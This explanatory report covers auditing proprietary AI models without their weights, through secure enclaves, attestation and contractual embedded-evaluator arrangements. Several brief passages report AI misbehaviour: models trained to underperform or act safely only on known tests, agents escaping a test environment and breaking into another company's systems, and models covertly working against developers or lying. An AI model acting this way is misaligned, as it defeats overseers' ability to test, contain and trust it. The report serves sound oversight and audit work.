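# Auditing AI models without access to their weights: key custody, secure hardware and attestation

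## What an outside audit without the weights involves

In an outside audit of an AI model, a person or body outside the company that owns the model (the developer) tests the model or checks the developer's claims. The developer usually will not hand over the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. An auditor with a copy of the weights could run the model on its own machines and ask it anything without telling anyone what it asked. Auditors can do this with openly released models, but they need another way to audit proprietary ones. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) knew of no outside evaluator that had received the weights of a leading model in order to keep its test questions private.

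Published proposals rely on contracts that give the auditor supervised use of the developer's systems, processors that can prove which software they loaded, and rules about who holds the encryption keys. Proposals often combine these measures.

### What each party wants hidden or proved

The developer worries about theft. Training the most advanced commercial models costs tens of millions of dollars, according to an estimate cited in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025), and a stolen copy of a dangerous model is also a security problem. Besides the weights, according to the paper, a developer may want to hide the model's architecture, the training methods and data, how the safeguards work, and any version of the model that never had safety training.

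Auditors worry that their test questions will leak. An auditor normally reaches a proprietary model through the developer's API (application programming interface, the channel by which outside software queries the model), so the questions arrive on the developer's servers in plain text. If the developer logs the questions and uses the logs in the next round of training, even by accident, the next model will have been trained on the test. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, who in 2024 found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. Because of this risk, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, let OpenAI's o3 model attempt only a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withheld the fully private set.

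*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer that knows the test could also deliberately train its model to underperform on those particular tasks, or to behave safely only on them. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars recognised the official test from cues such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure. A dishonest AI developer would not need a detector, because it generally knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise to keep no record of what passes through the API, but it is unclear whether outside evaluators get it or whether anyone could verify that a developer keeps the promise.

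Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict in set notation. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and $R_E$ what the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem if $P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset$. Reversing the roles gives $P_E$, what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and $R_M$, what the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem is mutual if $P_E \cap R_M$ is also non-empty. This can happen even though the owner has no real need to read the evaluator's questions, because the owner wants assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits, and the obvious way to get it is to watch the evaluation, which exposes the questions.

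Auditors who keep their methods secret from the developer give up some of its help. After one early audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known how they were working. Bucknall and colleagues respond that deeper access would make up for much of that lost help, and that independence is worth some duplicated effort.

Readers of the finished audit have neither the weights nor the test questions, so they cannot repeat the test or check whether the developer is selling the version that was tested. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, call this the edit problem, in which whoever stores something can alter it before passing it on and the recipient cannot tell. Users of the product want proof that its answers come from the audited model, and they also want their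 prompts kept private.

Two other companies, the cloud provider and the chip maker, are involved less directly. The cloud provider often owns the machines and, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), wants to host the work while assuring the others that it cannot read their weights or data. The chip maker supplies the proof that everyone else relies on, and has its own signing keys and closed firmware to protect. Regulators and other public bodies need a result they can act on, and may themselves hold sensitive questions, for example about cyberattacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a research agreement on secure evaluations with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for computing across organisations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

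### Degrees of access

How much an auditor can find out depends on its access to the model's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual scale from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. White-box access is full access to the weights, activations and gradients (which measure how the output would shift after a small change to the input or the weights), along with the freedom to fine-tune the model (train it further). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same three levels and notes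 that black-box evaluators sometimes also see the model's chain of thought, its written-out reasoning.

Casper and colleagues added a category of their own, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy the weights. Their comparison of what each level allows comes down to this:

| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box |
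|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions, hand-written attacks | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks guided by output probabilities | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks guided by gradients | no | no | yes | yes |
| Study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning | no | no | yes | yes |
| Copying the weights | no | no | no | yes |

Only the last row separates the two right-hand columns, and it is the row the developer cares about most. In principle, then, an auditor could have nearly all the scientific benefit of the weights without possessing them. (Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results, which no amount of querying can replace.)

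An audit without the weights can still expose information about the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that, resource limits aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because such access yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. Casper and colleagues think black-box access is not enough, because testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs and tend to miss failures that lie outside the usual test sets.

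Structured access means letting someone use a model without giving them a copy of it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that a model is both information, a file that people can copy, and a tool that people can use, so a developer can let people use the tool while keeping the file. The developer needs controls on use (who may ask what, and for which purpose) and controls on modification and reproduction, so that users cannot remove the controls on use. OpenAI's API for GPT-3 was an early example of structured access.

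An older and wider idea is structured transparency, which Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, define by asking who should be able to know what, when, and what they should be able to do with the knowledge. A bomb-sniffing dog is their example: it reports that a bag is safe and reveals nothing else about the contents. They break the aim into five parts, which carry over to an audit fairly directly:

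- Input privacy: the auditor computes on the weights, and the developer's model on the questions, without either side reading the other's material.
- Output privacy: nobody can work back from the published score to the weights or the questions.
- Input verification: the auditor can confirm which model went in.
- Output verification: both can confirm that the agreed test produced the score.
- Flow governance: no single party can change the rules alone.

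Shevlane's distinction is that structured transparency governs what people know about a system, and structured access also governs what they can do with it.

Casper and colleagues propose safeguards for deep access that keep the model on the developer's servers. These don't by themselves protect the auditor because, as Bucknall and colleagues object, the developer can then watch the test. A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and report only the result, but someone would have to watch the intermediary. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. Much of the interest in secure hardware comes from the hope that it could do the intermediary's job.

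### How an enclave proves what it loaded

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Confidential computing is the use of enclaves to protect data during processing. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

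In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell explains the remaining difficulty using a man in the audience, Phil. Someone asks Phil to run a program in an enclave because they do not trust him. Phil says he has done it, but they cannot rely on his word for the same reason. The proof has to come from the chip, and it takes several steps.

The maker permanently stores unique secret numbers in each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secrets leak, or the maker mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates, no check that depends on these signatures can be trusted.

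When the enclave starts, the machine measures its software. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file and that changes completely if the file changes at all. Each layer measures the next before handing over control. The firmware measures the operating system's core, which then measures the program running on top. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues stress that a layer must not be able to alter the record of its own measurement in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the internet engineers' reference description.

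The person checking now sends a nonce, a fresh random number. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce together to produce the attestation. Because the nonce is new, nobody can pass off an old attestation as current. In the design that Trask, Messing and colleagues describe, the attestation also includes a public key that the enclave generated at start-up. Only the software just measured can decrypt anything encrypted to that key, so another machine relaying a valid attestation cannot read it.

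The checker verifies the signature against the maker's certificate, confirms the nonce, and compares the measurements with the values it expects. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs) as well as an ordinary processor, so both must produce attestation reports. In Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), the client requires both reports before it sends any data. According to Intel's documentation, the expected values for NVIDIA's GPUs, called "golden measurements", come from a service NVIDIA runs. The checker therefore relies on NVIDIA for the chip, the certificate and the expected values.

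In an audit, the developer and the auditor both make the check, and they release data only if there is a match. The developer then sends the weights, or the key that decrypts them, and the auditor sends its questions. The enclave computes the score, returns it and shuts down. Google ran a pilot of this kind with one of its Gemini models, and Google DeepMind (2026) announced the pilot in August.

### When a hash means something

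The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for these promises to hold, from the chip's firmware to the audit program. A flaw in any layer can undo the protection the others provide. The parties cannot inspect the lowest layers because the chip maker's code is closed, but a checker can reject versions older than a chosen one.

An auditor who receives an unfamiliar hash for one of the layers above learns that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software, but not which. Publishing the source code is not enough, because whoever builds the program from it could add something. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the model's owner builds the program, the other parties cannot rule out an addition that reveals their data, and the owner faces the same risk if another party builds it. The usual remedy is a reproducible build, which anyone can repeat from source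 to get the identical file and therefore the same hash. The auditor can then compute the expected hash itself or ask someone it trusts to do so, and a single honest rebuilder who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution. Making a build reproducible can be difficult. In Google's pilot, outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because those builds take private signing keys as inputs.

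The following example of the check uses invented, shortened hashes. The auditor has rebuilt the software, knows which hashes to expect, and sends the nonce 7719.

| Item | Expected | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 3fa9…07 | 3fa9…07 |
| Operating system | b61c…e2 | b61c…e2 |
| Audit program | 58d0…4a | c7e3…91 |
| Nonce | 7719 | 7719 |

The signature is genuine and the report is fresh, but the third line fails because somebody has changed one settings file inside the audit program from "keep prompts: no" to "keep prompts: yes". The hash shows only that something changed, so the auditor's software withholds the questions, as it would if somebody had corrected a spelling mistake. Suppose the operator then sends last week's report, from before the change. All three hashes match, but the report contains the old nonce, 2054, and nobody can change the nonce without invalidating the signature.

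Machines often combine the measurements into one running value. If $m_1, m_2, m_3$ are the measurements and $H$ is the hash function, then $r_1 = H(m_1)$, $r_2 = H(r_1 \,\|\, m_2)$ and $r_3 = H(r_2 \,\|\, m_3)$, where $\|$ means "followed by". The changed settings file alters $m_3$ and therefore $r_3$, and a change to the firmware would alter $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$.

A match for one auditor on one day does not show that the operator runs the same software for everybody else. A transparency log addresses this. The operator can add entries to this public record but cannot quietly change or remove them, typically because each state of the log depends on the hashes of all earlier entries. If users' software refuses any enclave whose hash is missing from the log, the operator has to log even a special build meant for one victim, and others can see the entry and ask what it is. The log does not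 prevent a bad build, but it leaves evidence of one. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) includes a tamper-evident log in a design for checking AI reviews of grant proposals, and Bluemke and colleagues suggest a trusted registry of models, audits and findings.

### What attestation leaves open

Attestation proves which code a genuine chip loaded, but not that the code is secure. An enclave can load exactly the approved software and still leak everything if that software lets an administrator log in afterwards or sends copies of the data elsewhere, so somebody has to read the source code. A measurement of the program also may not identify the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program that can load many different models, so the record has to include a separate hash of the weights.

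Attestation can do even less to show that the test is valid, because a badly chosen set of questions yields a misleading score inside or outside an enclave. Bicakci describes the same limit in grant reviews, where attestation can show that the declared model and scoring rules processed the unaltered proposal, but not that the judgement was fair. These guarantees also depend on the hardware protecting its secrets, which some enclaves have failed to do.

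### Why most proposals use hardware

Some cryptographic methods would remove much of the need to trust a chip. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs, but they must exchange a great many messages. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, though even simple calculations then require much more computing. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone performed a computation correctly without revealing the secret inputs, but producing one for a large language model takes too much time and memory.

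Bicakci considers homomorphic encryption several orders of magnitude away from practical use on models of this type, and expects zero-knowledge proofs to become an option only in the medium to long term. Bucknall and colleagues also found that the zero-knowledge audit schemes they reviewed assume the developer can see the whole test, so these schemes protect the weights but not the test questions. Enclaves run the model at close to its ordinary speed, and Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA figure of under 5 per cent overhead. But the auditor and the developer must both trust the chip maker and the cloud provider not to collude against them.

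## The access auditors have now, by contract and agreement

For now, outside auditors of the leading models mostly rely on contracts for access. The developer lets named people use some of its systems, they promise to keep what they learn confidential, and the two sides agree on what the auditors may publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually negotiate these terms case by case and that the public rarely sees them. A developer can also heavily influence an assessment's timing, scope and outcome.

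The terms of access can be very restrictive. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days in OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

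### Information and time as well as the model

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box audits were not enough, focusing mainly on how far into the model an auditor could see. Charnock and colleagues treat that as one of three aspects of access, along with information about the model and the time allowed for the work.

Auditors sometimes have very little time. Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other evaluators get more than 20 business days, and some get no access before release. If evaluators have to wait for the commercial product, its safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and query limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics. With more time, evaluators can fix faulty tests and run them again, which makes them less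 likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there.

Information about training data, safeguards and the developer's own test results helps evaluators decide where to look and interpret what they find. If a model does badly on a test of a dangerous skill, it may lack the skill or be refusing to use it. An evaluator who can read the model's chain of thought has a better chance of telling which.

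Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | black-box | grey-box | white-box |
| Information about it | minimal | substantial | comprehensive |
| Might suit | a minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk | a significant jump in capability | a step change, or a release that depends on the result |

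They match the levels to wording in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in practical terms. On their reading, AL1 corresponds to what the code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to "more innovative" processes.

Deeper access also carries more risk for the developer. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model or study its safety filters learn how to get past its safeguards, and a malicious one could use a version of the model that never refuses to help with a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, on-site reading rooms and escorts. Setting up these measures takes staff time that a company may not have.

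Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and the conclusions mainly concern one particular system. They call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2 requires the auditor to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the company as a whole. They want the leading developers to reach it soon. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor makes progressively fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 can rule out any materially significant deception by the company.

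They judged in January 2026 that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. So on their account, even an auditor working at the best level then available could not exclude the possibility that the company was deceiving it. (Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out assessments of this kind and have an interest in getting more access.)

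### How much extra access helps

Neither scheme measures what an auditor gains from each additional level of access. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this, along with the gains from more queries and more computing power.

They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do the audit. Its resources are $r = (\ell, n, p)$. The level of access $\ell$ starts with the model's output, then adds its raw scores or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers one at a time, working back from the output. The number of queries is $n$, and $p$ is the number of parameters in the probe, a proxy for computing power. The probe $h$ uses the information $S$ that these resources provide to estimate the property of interest, $\hat{\psi} = h(S)$. The researchers tried several probe designs for each $r$ and kept the best score, $P(r)$.

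They then looked for combinations of access and number of queries that gave the same $P(r)$. If an auditor with little access and many queries does as well as one with a lot of access and few queries, each can substitute for the other to that extent, and an auditor who cannot get one can bargain for the other. They ran three audits of this kind.

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
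| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | queries and computing power |
| Detect that the developer has reported the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | access, especially to early hidden layers |
| Detect lies in a language model's replies | four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | access to a first hidden layer |

In the fairness audit, the probe estimated the gap between the model's average predictions for the two groups,

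$$\Delta = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=0]\,\big|,$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction and $a$ marks the group. This is an average over outputs, so it makes sense that more outputs would help more than a look inside. In the lie-detection audit, extra queries and computing power helped modestly. When the researchers tested the probes on types of lie that were missing from the training data, deeper access did not always help, but more computing power continued to.

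Goyal and colleagues built the classifiers from synthetic data and, unlike a real auditor, they knew the right answers. The four language models are openly released. $P(r)$ is only a lower bound, since a better method might get more out of the same resources. A regulator therefore can't tell from these results how much access to require for a frontier model, but they are evidence against the assumption that every audit needs the deepest access available.

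Experiments have given mixed results on how much deeper access helps auditors. In one auditing game, a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, but a team with only API access did not. In another comparison, lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that used its outputs.

Access mattered most in the swapped-response task, which is closest to the worry about dishonest developers. But an auditor who reads a model's internal signals through the developer's software still has to trust that they came from the right model and query.

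### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

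Anthropic's reason for this arrangement is that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing resources and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to see this information on the public's behalf, then share evidence and reasoned conclusions. METR publishes its own results and Anthropic cannot veto them, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

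METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report from early November, gives an idea of how much a company may remove. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to take out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

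The same access led to a public disagreement. Anthropic had shared a private version of its August risk report with METR. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer would not choose to publicise that second conclusion, so its publication is some evidence that METR controls its own verdicts.

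Redactions had mattered less in two earlier exercises. In 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found that the redactions in the public version were justified on balance and accurately marked. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Evidence may become harder to publish as auditors get closer to a company's research, but the three exercises addressed different questions and are too few to establish a trend.

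### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower and split among four organisations, which the company named on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on Transluce's announcement and on the passages from OpenAI reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
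| Apollo Research | whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | samples from that run's checkpoints, plus records of training, testing and monitoring |
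| Transluce | how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | a handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | training runs, in order to monitor and debug them | model internals, through Goodfire's own analysis platform |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms for auditor access. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site from early December. OpenAI approves each staff member beforehand, supplies the devices and pays for the computing, but does not pay Transluce. The team may ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected the conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and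 Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce controls its own report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the text in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The team will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. The board committee receives the full version.

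Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells the team only if OpenAI formally attests to it (a statement by the company, unrelated to a chip's attestation) or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so, which lets readers know that OpenAI would not confirm something, even if they never learn what the employee said.

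OpenAI can ask for delays as well as redactions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Goodfire's position differs in that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contracting.

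None of this is the "employee-level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint but credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible assessors. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

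None of these arrangements, as described, requires the developer to hand over a copy of the weights. METR has access to OpenAI's checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at points during training. OpenAI describes this access as sampling, which means running a checkpoint and collecting what it produces. Goodfire needs to see internal signals, which it can also do without taking a copy away. Transluce's published terms do not mention the weights. "Employee-like" access at Anthropic may not include them, because a company can keep many of its own employees away from the weights.

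### The dispute over publishing the evidence

Embedded evaluators see things they could not learn from any outside test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before its public release. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

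The more an evaluator learns in this way, the more of its evidence is confidential. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on expert verdicts when so much of the evidence is hidden. An auditor normally checks a clear claim against an agreed standard, but for the risk of losing control of AI there are no settled methods of measurement and few standardised claims to check. Cotra thinks such standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they cannot examine.

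Anthropic would reply that full publication would help attackers and reveal trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues largely accept this, and propose redacted reports for the public and complete ones for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce partly meets this proposal, since the complete report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

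METR's November assessment somewhat supports Cotra's argument. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other experts would be most useful for interpreting ambiguous evidence like this, but they cannot see it. Confidentiality is easier to defend when a result is clear-cut and the auditor only needs to report it.

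According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat an assessment that depended on six weeks inside a company.

### What a contract secures and what it leaves to trust

Contracts deal best with misconduct by the auditor. A developer can vet the auditor's staff, make them work on its own machines, log what they open and sue if they disclose it. Auditors also set their own rules. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename.

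A contract does not stop a third party from attacking the auditor. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. Such incidents give developers good reason to keep their weights on their own systems.

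Know-how is harder to contain than files. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another, and METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Need-to-know rules and separate teams only reduce the risk, because nobody can check what a person remembers.

The auditor gets less protection than the developer. Transluce may run some of its own tests on OpenAI's models, but it will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, and its published terms include no promise that OpenAI will not look at the questions. Such a promise would be as hard to verify as zero data retention. Keeping the auditor's questions private is therefore the clearest unmet need that secure hardware could address.

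A contract also cannot prove that the developer has shown the auditor everything relevant. Transluce can report each refusal, but it can only ask for things it knows about. Auditors have the right to explain how redactions affected a conclusion, but readers who cannot see the missing material must trust the auditor's reading of it. A finding may also go out of date within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it, so Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list the conditions under which they remain valid.

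Secure hardware would help with only some of this. An enclave cannot show whether a company handed over all its incident records, or what an engineer would say in an interview. METR and Apollo Research are going into these companies to examine many things like these, and they would still need a contract to see them.

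## Prototype audits inside secure hardware

An enclave might prove that a developer never looked at an auditor's questions, which a contract cannot do. Three groups have published designs for such audits and built at least part of them. Attestable Audits, from the University of Cambridge, runs ordinary benchmarks in an enclave and lets users check the result. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, wants auditors to study a model's internal signals too. In the third design, the "auditor in a box", a language model inside an enclave reads private records and releases only a verdict. Unlike Google's pilot with Gemini, these prototypes all used openly available models, so none involved a developer's secret weights.

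### Tying a score to a model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit involving a developer that will not share its weights, an auditor that shares its test only with a regulator, and a cloud company that neither side trusts. The auditor and the regulator first agree on a test program, $C$, and a set of questions, $D$. The rest takes place in three steps, each in a new enclave running public software. Each enclave starts by attesting to a fresh public key, which the parties use to encrypt whatever they send it.

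In the preparation step, which is optional, the developer sends its full model, $M$. The enclave compresses it into a smaller model, $M_q$, by quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. It hashes both models, returns the smaller one to the developer in encrypted form, and publishes an attestation that contains the two hashes. This step exists because some enclaves have too little memory for the full model. If the developer did the compression on its own machines, it could substitute a better-behaved model and nobody would know. (Whether a test of the compressed model says enough about the full one is a separate question.)

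For the audit, the developer sends $M_q$ to a new enclave, and the auditor sends $C$ and $D$. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents the auditor's program and the model's code from altering the enclave's software or its earlier measurements. The program returns a single aggregate result, $R$, such as the percentage of correct answers. The enclave then publishes an attestation that ties $R$ to the model, the program and the questions.

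In the serving step, another enclave fetches the earlier attestations from a transparency log and includes them in its own attestation. The developer loads the model, and the enclave stops if the model's hash does not match. Users then send encrypted prompts, and each reply comes with an attestation.

| Step | What the enclave does | What its attestation ties together |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | compresses the model | hash of $M$, hash of $M_q$ |
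| Audit | runs the test | hashes of $M_q$, $C$ and $D$, and the result $R$ |
| Serving | answers a user | hash of the model, the prompt, the reply, and $R$ |

Each attestation also contains the measurement of the enclave's software, which anyone can rebuild and compare.

Suppose the log contains two records (the hashes in this example are invented). A preparation record links the full model 9d2e to the compressed model 61fa, and an audit record links 61fa to a score of 51 per cent. A user whose reply carries the hash 9d2e can follow the two records to the score. If the developer then fine-tunes the model, even slightly, its hash changes to 07bb. No record links 07bb to a score, so the enclave will not serve the fine-tuned model.

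A user who gets a harmful reply from a model that passed its audit can take the attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audited model wrote the reply. Schnabl and colleagues imagine the operator of a self-driving car similarly using an attestation in court after an accident, to show that the car was running the model the auditor had tested. But the user never sees the audit questions. The hash of $D$ proves that nobody swapped them, but the user has to rely on the auditor and the regulator to judge whether they were good questions.

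The design is meant to withstand people who intercept network traffic and operators with physical access to the machine, but not attacks that knock the service offline. Each user session gets a fresh enclave with empty memory and no disk, so nothing from one person's prompts remains for the next. The published protocols omit some details that a real service would need, including protection against replayed messages and a way to replace old keys. The prototype also runs in Amazon's cloud and relies on Amazon's signature to make its attestations believable, so everyone has to trust the cloud company, which the design was supposed to avoid. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, which would make the result harder to fake but create more places where secrets could leak.

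### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues used AWS Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without a GPU, as a deliberate lowest common denominator among enclave technologies. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects; ToxicChat, which tests for toxic replies; and a summarisation test, scored by how closely the summary matches a reference in meaning. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on two cloud machines without an enclave, and an uncompressed version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

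| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens (word pieces) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

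At these prices the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure is 21.7 times, but that matches the four-core machine without an enclave. The paper's other headline ratio, 2.2, compares the enclave with the same four-core machine, and the two have to be multiplied:

$$\frac{5.80}{0.12} = \frac{5.80}{2.61}\times\frac{2.61}{0.12} \approx 2.2\times 21.7 \approx 48$$

Most of this comes from running the model without a GPU. On the same number of cores, the enclave slowed the model by only about 10 per cent. The enclave doubled the hourly price because it shares its machine with an ordinary host system, so the researchers had to rent a larger machine to give it four cores.

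At 1.84 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours, compared with roughly eight minutes on the GPU. The slower speed is tolerable for a few hundred multiple-choice questions, but a million tokens, which an audit of AI agents on long tasks could easily use, would take more than six days.

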